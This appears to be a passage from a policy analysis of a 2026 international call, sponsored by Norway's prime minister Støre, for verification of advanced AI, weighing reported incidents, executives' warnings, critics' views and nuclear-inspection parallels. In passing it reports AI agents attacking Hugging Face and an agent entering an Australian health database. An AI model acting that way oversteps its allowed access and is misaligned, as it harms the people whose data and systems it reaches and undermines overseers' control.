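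In those weeks OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and other developers disclosed incidents. The Center on International Cooperation reports that the UN's scientific panel published an account of the Hugging Face attack just as the General Assembly opened. The text of the call published by the Office of the President of Finland mentions incidents first, then warnings from scientists and executives, and then asks everyone to "act now". This is good evidence that the incidents helped to persuade governments, or at least gave them an argument they could use in public. Albanese may also have known about the OpenAI agent that entered an Australian health database when he signed, since he disclosed the incident only two days later.

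Støre himself gives more weight to the company warnings. In the interview that Digi.no published on 16 September, he said they were why he had contacted colleagues abroad. The interview does not mention Hugging Face.

Earlier warnings had not led governments to ask for verification. OpenAI's leaders suggested an IAEA-style body in 2023, and in September 2025 the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* stated that some advanced systems had "already exhibited deceptive and harmful behavior". In 2026 the warnings came alongside documented attacks, and from executives who wanted their own companies to move more slowly. A prime minister calling for oversight could now quote the executives whose companies he wanted to oversee. The attacks and the executives' warnings together seem likely to have mattered more than either alone, but this is inferred from the timing and from one sponsor's account.

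Governments were able to include the strong sentence because they wrote the text without Washington and Beijing. They had always had that option, though, so it does not explain the timing. Chance also played a part, since the same incidents might have led only to speeches without the dinner in Rovaniemi.

Nuclear history offers a parallel, because it shows that a shock can make governments willing to discuss an institution but not to obey it. Hatz summarises research by Zaidi and Dafoe on the years from 1944 to 1951, when the shock of the atomic bomb led the great powers to seriously discuss giving an international organisation control of dangerous nuclear work, an idea that would normally have seemed naive. Most of the proposals failed as the Cold War set in.

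A less flattering explanation for the number of signatures is that signing required very little. Malcolm Langford, a law professor at the University of Oslo, thought politicians felt they needed to show they were acting while knowing they had no power over American companies. He told the Norwegian broadcaster NRK that the call contained no treaty, obligation or sanctions, and described it as a promise to want to make rules (Eriksen (2026), in *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop*). Morten Goodwin, a professor of AI at the University of Agder, agreed that the call had no real power but said such appeals might achieve something in the long run.

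Langford's view explains the breadth of support better than the incidents do. Leaders who had never proposed an inspectorate could endorse "exploring" one without promising money, staff or legislation. But Langford's view does not explain why they chose the word "verification" over the softer language earlier summits had used to express concern. The incidents had probably made that language look inadequate.

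### Why compelled international access still did not appear

The signatories could ask companies to give evaluators "sufficient access", but they could not grant it themselves. Access to most frontier models would require the consent of the United States or China. According to Eriksen, Støre accepted that international control could not succeed unless both countries were involved. A demand for compulsory inspection would have invited an immediate refusal from Washington and might have ended the discussion he was trying to start. Støre has not said that this is why he omitted it, but it is consistent with his decision to leave open where the work should continue.

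A right to inspect would also have applied to the signatories, so Germany, Canada and the United Arab Emirates would have had to decide whether to let foreign inspectors into their companies and data centres. The Emirates had stressed sovereignty in Geneva. European governments had less need to raise the question, because the European Commission had gained its power to demand access seven weeks earlier. They could support verification abroad and rely on European law to compel access.

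Middle powers also lacked the superpower support that had made nuclear inspection possible. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that a multilateral agreement is unlikely until the major powers share a view of what would make AI development stable and see a benefit in restraining themselves. If they are right, better drafting by middle powers would not have been enough to secure one.

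West Germany and Japan won limits on inspection because the superpowers needed both countries to ratify the NPT. Middle powers that want to widen inspection would need to control something the United States and China want as much as the superpowers wanted ratification. The September signatories controlled access to their own markets, but they neither offered it in exchange for inspection nor threatened to withhold it.
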